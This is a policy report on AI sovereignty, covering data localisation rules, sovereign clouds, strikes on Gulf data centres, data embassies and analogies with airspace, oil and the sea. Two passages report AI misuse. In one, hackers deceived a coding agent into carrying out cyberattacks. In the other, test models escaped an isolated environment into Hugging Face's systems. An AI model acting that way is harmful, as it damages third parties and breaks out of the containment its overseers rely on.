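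A ban on transfer stops data from going to certain places or people. The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, forbids American companies from selling the health records of more than 10,000 Americans, or the genomes of more than 100, to buyers in China, Russia and other listed countries. The ban also covers companies elsewhere that are at least half owned by such buyers. The data can still leave the United States, since an American company may sell it to a German one if the contract forbids resale to the listed countries.

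The EU's GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately, or if the sender uses approved contract terms or another recognised safeguard.

China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data in the country and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Since March 2024, other companies have been allowed to export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any such procedure.

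A government that mainly wants to inspect records may not need localisation rules. OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) notes that New Zealand lets companies keep business records abroad as long as the records stay intact and officials can access them. It reports that only 14% of localisation measures directly target personal data. Most concern banking and payments, the public sector, telecommunications or cloud computing, where governments often want supervisors to have access to data.

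### Two governments, one server

In 2013 an American judge ordered Microsoft to hand over a suspect's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act. The law covers any data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider under American jurisdiction, wherever it is stored.

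The statute lets a provider ask an American court to cancel such an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with Washington, as Britain has. For other countries, the provider has to rely on judges' general reluctance to make companies break foreign law.

In its *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook's transfers. The court found that American agencies could collect more of foreigners' data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective remedy in court. Companies can still send data abroad under approved contract terms, but they must now check whether the destination's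 laws allow the recipient to honour those terms, and stop sending data if they do not.

The judgment gave European companies a reason to store data in Europe, because doing so involves no transfer. Local storage helps less if the company storing the data is American. France's Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical research, kept its records with Microsoft in the Netherlands. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court accepted that it could not rule out American demands for these records, but it let the arrangement continue. The Hub has since chosen the French provider Scaleway, as the Assemblée nationale heard in April 2026.

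On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could promise that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Testifying under oath, he answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that", according to All About Industries. ActuIA reports that Microsoft's representatives said the company would hand over data if compelled.

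Carniaux was describing what could happen. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a later hearing, quotes Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, as saying under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. She added that the CLOUD Act does not allow bulk access, since a judge must find probable cause that the content contains evidence of a serious crime. But this safeguard applies to criminal investigations. The court in *Schrems II* was concerned about foreign intelligence programmes, which did not require a warrant for each person.

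The EU claims a similar power. Under a 2023 regulation that has applied since August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored. European governments therefore object mainly to being subject to such orders.

In 2023 the Commission approved a replacement for the Privacy Shield after the US government promised tighter limits on surveillance and a new review body. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who chaired the inquiry at which de Bilbao testified, challenged the replacement, lost in September 2025 and appealed. If his appeal succeeds, companies will again need another legal basis for many data transfers to the United States.

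Location matters much more when the operator is local too. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a data centre run by a company backed by the Guizhou provincial government, and stored the encryption keys in China. Chinese police who wanted an account's contents no longer had to go through the American legal system and could use Chinese law instead. The control China gained was over its own citizens' data, which is sometimes the purpose of localisation.

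### What a "sovereign cloud" contains

Cloud companies now sell services that they describe as sovereign, and governments buy them to use AI without exposing themselves to foreign orders. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey, mainly found that these services give customers more control over some parts of the system but usually change the form of their dependence on American suppliers instead of ending it. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google, although the main finding is not flattering to these companies.

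The data centre building is the easiest part to keep at home. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories". These are ready-made AI data centres, often run by a national telecoms company. Such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. A domestic data centre lets a government inspect the site and gives local researchers computing power they may never have had.

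#### The operator

The choice of operator determines who can read the data and who receives a foreign court's order. In the cheapest arrangement, an American company runs the service and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so Microsoft cannot read their stored data. This protection works less well for AI, because a computer normally has to decrypt a document before a model can summarise it. Some chips keep the decrypted text in a protected area that the operator cannot see, but the customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

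Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the companies remain subject to American jurisdiction. Amazon has gone further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from its worldwide network and run only by staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so an American court could find that the parent company controls the data.

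French companies run two services on American technology. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's. Microsoft says it has no shares in Bleu and no control over its operations. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote. An American order to Google would not easily reach the data, because Google does not hold it.

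France's security standard for sensitive data, SecNumCloud, encourages this arrangement by limiting foreign ownership. Shareholders from outside the EU may each hold no more than 24% of a certified provider, and no more than 39% together. Airline treaties similarly use ownership to decide whose carriers may fly a route. But the French state applies the standard only to data that is particularly sensitive and likely to cause serious harm if breached. Auditors told the Assemblée nationale in March 2026 that ministries had no common method for identifying such data.

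#### Software

Bleu cannot run without Microsoft's software, and S3NS cannot run without Google's. If the US government banned Microsoft and Google from supplying them, the services would probably keep working for a while, because their machines are separate from the American networks. But they would stop receiving updates, and their operators would have to find and fix security flaws in code they did not write.

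Disconnected clouds, which defence ministries and intelligence agencies use, have the same weakness, although an American company cannot simply switch them off because they run on the customer's own premises, sometimes without an internet connection. A European provider such as OVHcloud depends less on American cloud software but offers fewer services.

#### Chips, and how few companies supply them

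Almost every sovereign cloud needs chips from the same few companies. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) reports that Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan makes more than 90% of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. France's SiPearl and Japan's Rapidus are trying to provide alternatives, but neither can yet replace Nvidia or TSMC.

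The cloud market is also concentrated. Latombe told the Assemblée nationale hearing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European market. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because Epoch AI found only 10–20% of the world's total.

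Other countries will struggle to catch up. The World Economic Forum puts worldwide investment in AI infrastructure from 2010 to 2024 at a little over $600 billion. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for infrastructure.

A foreign supplier cannot normally switch off chips that a country already has. Dependence on foreign suppliers becomes a problem when the chips wear out or the country needs more, because American export rules still apply to chips outside the United States.

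#### The model

OpenAI offers to run its models in partner countries and adapt them to local languages. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such partnerships in June 2026. Partner countries cannot inspect the models or retrain them independently, and OpenAI can change its plans, as it did when it shelved a large data centre project in Britain. Hosting a closed American model at home would not have kept it available during the June ban.

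A country has the most control when it runs an open-weight model on a disconnected cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues note that most companies selling models for local languages adapt open-weight ones made in the United States.

A sovereign cloud therefore helps more with some tasks than others. A land registry needs secrecy, reliable storage and software that changes slowly, and a French-run service can provide most of that. Such a service helps much less with work that needs a closed frontier model.

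### What localisation costs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the World Trade Organization estimated the costs with a model of the world economy. They surveyed companies about the cost of data rules and used trade statistics to estimate how much data restrictions raise the cost of exporting. They then put both results into the model to calculate how production, prices and trade would adjust in each country.

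| If every country did this | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Removed its existing localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| Required only local storage, in all sectors | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| Required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
| Required local storage and banned transfers in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

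The gain from a storage duty arises because some countries already have stricter rules and would be relaxing them. Low-income countries would gain about 1% of GDP for this reason, while high-income countries, most of which would be adding a new duty, would lose about 0.1%. The summary of the OECD and WTO's report gives the worldwide effect as a loss of less than 0.1%, but its main text gives a gain. Either way, the effect is tiny because managing data is a small part of most companies' costs. A storage duty raises total costs by no more than 0.4% in any sector.

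Banning transfers costs far more because it cuts companies off from foreign customers and suppliers. A company with support staff in Manila, for example, could no longer show them its customers' accounts. In the trade statistics, a moderate tightening of data rules raised the cost of exporting some business services by more than a fifth.

These estimates have weak foundations. Only 85 companies completed the survey, three quarters of them large and 25 of them Japanese. On average, they expected a storage duty combined with a transfer ban to raise their data management costs by 55%. But the researchers assumed a 500% increase for any company that said it would have to stop operating, as about 8% of respondents did. That assumption accounts for roughly 40 of the 55 percentage points. The model takes the cost of a ban mainly from trade statistics, which are more reliable, but its data on the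 world economy date from 2017, before generative AI.

In 2014 ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated smaller losses for individual countries from data rules that seven economies had passed or proposed. It put the losses at 0.1% of GDP in India, 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. The two studies modelled different rules, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found that strict rules cost much more than mild ones.

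Sun and Trefler found in a 2023 study, cited by the OECD and WTO, that adopting AI raised a digital service's number of foreign users tenfold, but only about half as much in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

The OECD and WTO's model leaves out most of what governments hope to gain. It includes a benefit from privacy safeguards, because customers may buy more from companies they trust, but none from localisation itself. The OECD and WTO justify this partly by noting that data is not necessarily safer at home. About 70% of the companies they surveyed either doubted that localisation improved security, privacy or innovation, or were unsure. But a company's sales would not reflect how much a bank supervisor gains from being able to inspect records during a crisis. The OECD and WTO acknowledge that the model also omits economies of scale and network effects, which some governments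 count on when they use localisation to build up a domestic industry. Nor does the model account for the risk that a foreign government cuts off a service or that somebody destroys a data centre.

### Drones over the Gulf

That last risk became real in March 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began to report failures. Amazon confirmed the next day that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

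About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Reuters called the attack the first known military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March. In April the damage spread to a second group of data centres there, taking AWS's whole Bahrain region offline.

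On 15 September Amazon announced that some of the data was permanently lost. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), customers lost everything they had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon said most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

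Amazon had designed its backup system for smaller disruptions. Each AWS region has several zones, or separate groups of data centres, so that if a fire or power cut stops one, the others can take over. But the zones are within about 100 kilometres of each other because they have to exchange data quickly. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. Customers were responsible for keeping any copies further away.

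Emirati law made it harder to keep copies of data abroad. The law firm Hadef & Partners warns that a company that automatically switches its Emirati data to a foreign data centre in a crisis may break localisation rules and even commit a crime. The central bank normally requires banks to keep customer data in the country. After the strikes, it issued letters temporarily allowing them to move some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

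Nobody has shown that localisation rules caused any of the permanent losses. Some customers may not have paid for a second copy. But the regulator's quick change of policy suggests that it saw the rule as an obstacle to recovery. The danger of keeping every copy at home is greatest in small countries such as Bahrain, where a drone that can reach one data centre can reach them all. India or China can keep copies thousands of kilometres apart without sending anything abroad.

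Foreign ownership may have added to the risk. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the attacks and said it had struck Amazon for supporting the American military. A domestic operator might have been a less attractive target, though missiles also hit places with no connection to American technology.

Ukraine required government data to stay on servers in the country until about a week before Russia's invasion in 2022, when parliament changed the law. Microsoft told the French National Assembly that it then helped move Ukrainian data and critical services to data centres elsewhere in Europe.

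### Data embassies

A state that stores its records abroad protects them from an attack at home but exposes them to the host state's courts and police. A data embassy is meant to prevent that exposure. The host state agrees by treaty or law to treat the other state's data as beyond its reach, roughly as it treats a foreign embassy.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in June 2017. Estonia keeps its land register, population register and other essential records in digital form, and feared a cyberattack or a Russian occupation. Backups in its ordinary embassies would have had legal protection, but embassies are poor places for large computer systems. The Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects diplomats, covers the premises of a diplomatic mission, but lawyers were unsure whether this included a rented room in a commercial data centre.

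The 2017 agreement removed the doubt by barring Luxembourg's officials from entering the Estonian area without Estonia's consent and from searching or seizing the equipment and data inside. Estonia controls its servers there and could run essential services from Luxembourg if it lost its territory. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

Saudi Arabia wants to offer this kind of protection on a much larger scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create three kinds of hub:

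- A private hub would serve one foreign government, which would run it under its own law after signing an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre, and the law of the foreign government that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia would apply there.
- A virtual hub would be open to private customers. A Saudi provider would store their data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that state's court orders.

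The virtual hub goes well beyond the Estonian model, because it would give ordinary companies' data a foreign legal status. A German manufacturer could use cheap Saudi electricity to run an AI model while its data stayed under German law. Saudi Arabia would gain investment and customers in return for giving up much of the authority that localisation laws are meant to secure.

An agreement of this kind binds only the host. If a guest state used an American cloud company in its data embassy, an American court could still order that company to disclose the data, whatever the host had promised. Estonia reduces this risk by controlling its own servers. A guest state that wanted to run advanced AI in a Saudi hub would also need chips that the US government allowed into Saudi Arabia.

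A host could also break its promise. The guest state would then have a legal claim but no police in the host country to enforce it, much as Qatar could complain about closed airspace in 2017 but could not reopen it. The World Economic Forum has proposed a common framework for such agreements to make guests more confident that hosts will keep them.

Laws do not protect data centres from drones. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law that let customers from approved foreign states store data in Bahraini data centres under their own states' laws. Eight years later Amazon's cloud region there was offline and some of its customers' data was lost. Saudi Arabia is within range of the same weapons, so a government choosing where to keep its backups would have to consider the host's enemies as well as its laws. Luxembourg suits Estonia partly because it is about 1,600 kilometres away and has no border with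 Russia.

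## Where does the comparison with airspace hold, and where does it fail?

Governments could trade rights to cross their airspace partly because a state can see an aircraft arrive and force it to land, and because a crash, a spy flight or a bomb harms the country underneath. Every state also had airspace to offer in return for access elsewhere, and on most large routes several airlines wanted to fly. A government could cancel one airline's permission without stopping it from flying to other countries.

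AI meets some of these conditions, but which ones often depends on whether people use a model over a network or have downloaded its weights.

| What made the air bargain work | Model used remotely | Model that people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| The state can see the crossing | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The state can stop it | Mostly, for ordinary users | Not at the border, though it can act against large operators at home |
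| The harm falls on the state that gives permission | Partly | Partly |
| Each side has something of like value to trade | Only a few states do | Nobody needs to trade, because the copy is free |
| Several carriers compete | Yes for ordinary work, much less for cyber defence | Yes, because anyone with enough chips can run it |
| A state can withdraw permission without destroying the service | Yes | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

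### What crosses the border

A foreign government's aircraft infringes a country's sovereignty by flying over it without permission. The International Court of Justice held this in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States, in a passage that *State Jurisdiction over Air and Space* quotes. Under that rule, a state need not show that the flight caused damage.

The airspace rule fits a remote model badly because the model need not enter the country. If a student in Nairobi asks Fable a question, the weights and chips can stay in Virginia. The answer reaches Kenya only because the student asked for it, whereas people living under a flight path have no say in who flies over them. Kenya can regulate the service only on the basis of its effects on Kenyans.

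The Institut de Droit International's 1906 resolution, which let radio signals pass unless a state's security required it to block them, is a better match for access to AI models than the aviation treaties are. Most democracies treat foreign chatbots roughly this way.

AI traffic is also harder for governments to monitor than air traffic. Radar detects an aircraft whether or not the pilot cooperates. A network operator can usually tell which service a customer connects to, but encryption hides what they exchange. If a Kenyan company builds an American model into its own app, customers connect only to the Kenyan company, and the government would have to ask that company which model it uses.

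A downloaded model enters the country as a file that looks like any other large download, and border officials cannot turn it back. But the state has more authority over the copy than over a visiting aircraft, because the copy stays in the country and somebody there has to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Police can enter a data centre with that much equipment, but they have little chance of finding a small model on a laptop.

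### Harm from a model that nobody there uses

A state that refuses entry to a dangerous aircraft protects its own people, because an aircraft can only crash on what is below it. Some harms from AI work the same way. If a chatbot leaks Italians' conversations, the harm falls on Italy, and Italy can set conditions for the chatbot's use there.

Hackers, however, can use a model against a country that has never allowed it in. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the hackers persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, then used it to attack about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government agencies. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic is the only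 source for most of this, and nobody outside the company has verified how well the campaign worked.

A country with a bank on the target list could have banned every Anthropic model without preventing the attack. The ban would only have stopped the bank from using the same models to defend itself. For harms like this, safeguards at the developer and in the supplier state matter much more than whether the victim state permits the model.

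### What a country can offer in return

Every state acquired airspace along with its land, so even a poor country had something that foreign airlines needed, but very few states have an AI model that other countries want. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. About 40% of the model projects now train a model from scratch, mostly because governments fear losing access to foreign ones. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and all of them are far behind the best. If the United States gave such a country access to an American model in exchange for access to the country's own, the United States would gain almost nothing.

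This may set the standard too high. In 1944 the United States had most of the long-range airliners, and many other countries had little to offer except passengers and places to land. Every country today can offer AI developers customers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting foreigners off is expensive for them, but that the June order went ahead anyway. The developers would bear most of the lost revenue, and a government worried about security may be willing to impose that loss.

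Some countries have more to bargain with. Woodward and Rogoyski mention the Netherlands and Taiwan, for their roles in chipmaking, and China, which dominates the supply of several raw materials. The United Arab Emirates had money to invest and accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Kenya can offer customers and cheap geothermal electricity, which are useful to a supplier but easy to find elsewhere.

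Competition between suppliers could make up for a country's weak bargaining position, because the country can still switch suppliers. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023, and by less than three points in March 2026. A customer who loses an American model has good alternatives for summarising contracts or writing ordinary code.

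The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which was the reason for the June ban. In July British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in software that runs code from web pages. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference.

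The AI market also differs from aviation because the developer of a closed model both builds and operates it. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, but hundreds of airlines fly them, and a country without an aircraft factory can still have an airline. Any cloud company can operate an open-weight model, much as an airline can fly an aircraft it didn't build. CNAS finds that Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen. Hosting open-weight models is therefore the part of the AI business that most resembles the airline market, although no government can withdraw those models.

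### Who can stop the service

The comparison with airspace is most misleading about who has control. The Chicago Convention recognises a state's right to keep foreign aircraft out, and the state an aircraft enters is usually best able to stop it. With a remote model, the supplier state can cut off service more quickly and completely than the state where people use it. DeepSeek's website kept working after Italy's order against it, but Washington's letter to Anthropic led to Fable going offline everywhere within hours.

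User states also tend to want access, whereas airspace sovereignty gives them the power to exclude. British ministers spent June trying to get Fable back. Their position was like Qatar's in 2017, when its neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft. A treaty recognising each state's sovereignty over the AI used on its territory would have confirmed Britain's power to block Fable, which nobody disputed, but would not have helped it restore the service.

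### Aircraft parts for Russia

Suppliers have power in aviation too. In February and March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments banned the sale of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia. Russian airlines flew mostly Airbus and Boeing jets, and foreign companies owned hundreds of them. The EU gave its leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. Russia responded with a law that let airlines keep the aircraft and register them in Russia. The bans did not affect Russia's sovereignty over its airspace.

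More than four years later, most of the aircraft were still flying. HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 130 of the 673 aircraft at eleven airlines, which carry more than 90% of Russia's air passengers, were out of service in June 2026. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) describes a similar share in October as double the normal rate. The shortage of parts therefore probably accounts for about half of the grounded aircraft, or one in ten of the whole fleet. Salisbury's *Wings Still Clipped?* (2025), a study of military and civil aviation, also concludes that Russia has kept its aircraft flying despite persistent trouble obtaining electronics and machine tools.

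Sanctions hurt some Russian airlines more than others. According to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026), the state-controlled Aeroflot group kept most of its fleet in service, but nearly 30% of the aircraft at the other large airlines were grounded. S7, the largest private airline, had lost the use of about 32% of its fleet, mainly because of engine problems. Airlines with many newer Western aircraft struggled most.

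Russia's experience is a good guide to what would happen if the United States stopped selling AI chips to a country that already had some. The data centres would keep working, engineers could repair broken machines with parts from others, and the newest equipment would probably be the hardest to maintain. It is a poor guide to remote access, because Russian airlines had the aircraft in their hangars, while Anthropic's customers had no copy of Fable.

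Russia has also found it hard to replace its suppliers. It asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance, but Euronews notes that the Vietnamese airlines would have risked Western sanctions because the jets would have been made by Airbus or Boeing. In November the Russian government was planning a ticket surcharge to support domestic manufacturers, according to Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026).

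Satellite navigation resembles remote AI more closely than aircraft parts do. A GPS user owns a receiver but not the satellites, and the American government can switch off or degrade the signal. It deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough for even American allies to build an alternative. Europe funded Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

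The GPS case suggests that countries will build their own AI models even if the United States never cuts them off again. But a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a leading model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training the leading models has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Europe could afford to build Galileo once, but to match the best models it would have to pay for a new model almost every year.

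### Oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, by a historian and three AI researchers, compares the companies that now sell "sovereign" AI with the British and American companies that produced oil in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Governments gave the oil companies exclusive rights to land under contracts called concessions. The oil lay in the host country's soil, but foreigners owned the equipment and knew how to run it. In Iran, the company that became BP calculated the government's royalties with formulas so technical that they helped the company settle disputes on its own terms.

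In the 1970s, new contracts gave host governments formal ownership, but many still could not inspect the companies' operations closely. A study quoted in the paper warned that such countries might have only "token authority" over them. Training programmes had mostly taught local staff to operate particular companies' machinery, while research and engineering stayed abroad.

The oil comparison therefore implies that a country can own its AI data centres long before it controls them, and that control will depend on who learns to build and change the systems. The airspace comparison does not raise this issue, because a country gains no claim to an airline's technology by letting it cross. The paper finds signs of the same pattern in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies on Nvidia software, which costs companies at least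 $4,500 per chip each year. The paper suggests that governments measure how much general skill a foreign supplier leaves behind. Aramco, now owned by the Saudi state, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries.

The history of oil also suggests that a host government gains power once a foreign company has built something it cannot move. Governments in the region eventually used that power to take over the industry, though not every attempt succeeded. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, British technicians left, the large oil companies organised a boycott, and exports almost stopped. By the 1970s, oil-producing countries had more trained staff, and buyers were short of oil.

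A government that seized an American data centre today would probably be in a position closer to Iran's in 1951, when it nationalised its oil industry. Its position would also get worse with time, because AI chips go out of date within a few years, while oil keeps its value underground. The owner of a closed model could also delete its copy from the data centre as soon as it heard of the seizure.

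The paper acknowledges an important difference between the two industries. Oil companies came to obtain a resource, while AI companies say they are supplying one. But the paper responds that AI companies also take data and electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that countries should not export their data for others to "refine" and sell back to them, as happened with Iranian oil. The paper links this to a 1962 United Nations resolution, which declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and should use it for national development.

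Electricity fits the comparison better than data does. A country that sends power to a foreign company's chips cannot use that power for anything else. But copying data does not use it up, and developers have already collected much of what is on the public web. No group of countries could cut off the supply of data the way Arab producers restricted oil in 1973.

### The high seas

No state is sovereign over the high seas. A ship there is subject to the law of its flag state, the country that registered it, and other states may not normally stop it. If AI were governed the same way, authority over a model would follow the developer's nationality, whereas under the airspace comparison each country would decide for its own territory. The June order fitted the maritime comparison because it bound Anthropic wherever its customers were.

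Under the law of the sea, shipowners can choose a lenient flag, and many register in Panama or Liberia. AI companies have found it harder to escape strict rules by relocating. Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, but Beijing still stopped its sale to Meta. A developer that left the United States would still need chips that American export rules cover.

Countries regain control over foreign ships in port, where they can refuse entry or detain an unsafe vessel. App stores, banks and hospitals play a similar role for AI, because a government can tell them which foreign models they may offer or use. The comparison with the sea therefore explains better than the one with airspace why regulators so often act through local businesses instead of against the developer.

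The comparison fails for the machines themselves, because every data centre on land stands in some country's territory and AI has no equivalent of the open ocean. Any navy may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but no police force may enter another country to seize a hacker's servers. This could change if companies succeed in moving AI data centres into space, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* notes that some are trying to do. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registered an object in orbit keeps jurisdiction over it, much as a state has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag.

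The freedom of the seas has also shrunk as states have found reasons and ways to limit it. In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals under the seabed off American coasts, and other countries made larger claims. The United Nations convention of 1982 gave coastal states rights over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore but left foreign ships free to sail through. Governments may extend their authority over AI in the same way, claiming control of particular uses as they become able to enforce their claims and leaving most traffic alone.

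## What are the strongest arguments for national control and for free operation?

Most governments could already require foreign AI services to get permission before operating. People who call for AI sovereignty often want governments to do this and also to pay for their own models and data centres, but these are separate questions. Several of the best arguments for national control support the spending but give little reason to keep foreign models out.

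### Self-government

Governments increasingly use AI to make decisions about their own citizens. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, points out that an algorithm can determine who receives a public service, when they receive it and where officials enforce the law. If a foreign company controls the algorithm, voters who dislike the results cannot remove the people responsible. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, worries about the same problem between countries and warns against a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

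Language and values are part of this argument. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and that Taiwan built its own partly as a counterweight to Chinese models. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries that supply AI to respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws.

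Critics usually reply that national control may not give the public any control. *Re-Coding Agency* (2025), from the American think tank New America, asks "sovereignty for whom?", since political and business elites can take most of the benefit while citizens get more surveillance. *Sovereign AI* (2025), by Singh and Sengupta, raises a related problem in India, where the central government owns the AI infrastructure but the states often decide questions of language and culture. A model that reflects the preferences of officials in Delhi might not suit people in Tamil Nadu much better than one from California.

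Self-government is a good reason for a state to regulate how its own agencies use AI. A parliament can require an official to review every benefit refusal, wherever the model comes from. The argument is weaker when a citizen chooses a foreign chatbot, because blocking it overrides her choice.

### Defence and cyber security

After the June ban, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the best models in drones, air defence and cyber security now decide "who wins and who loses in warfare". *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with air power. A country that buys foreign fighters but cannot build them always depends on its supplier, and one that flies from another state's airfields can lose access to them. Armies also have reason to fear leaks or interference if they analyse data on a foreign company's cloud.

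Cyberattacks make dependence on foreign AI more dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published tests of AI models on a simulated attack against a large organisation. The best model completed more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt, while the best public models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. When a supplier state cuts off a whole country, that country's defenders lose more than its attackers, who can still use false accounts or open-weight models.

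But this is mainly an argument for access to strong models. A country that refused foreign models and built its own would usually be defending itself with weaker ones. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful attacks still exploit basic security failures such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that much defensive work, including sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model.

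Permission rules would also miss some of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. A rule about which services may operate in a country does not cover a developer's internal tests. The security argument for national control is strongest for military secrets, where an army may reasonably prefer a weaker model on its own machines to a better one on someone else's.

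### Being cut off

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, responded to the June ban by calling for "increased and open European digital autonomy". Its *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two earlier examples of American law interrupting digital services. Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would stop serving Venezuela because of an American executive order, but soon obtained a licence to continue. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been unable to use American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025.

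The council concedes that hosting an American service on French soil would not prevent it from being cut off. It therefore wants Europe to do its own frontier research and to reserve part of its public computing power for that research.

The main objection to national control is cost. If the trend Woodward and Rogoyski describe continues, one training run for a large frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs up to 180 megawatts. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" of about that size. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000.

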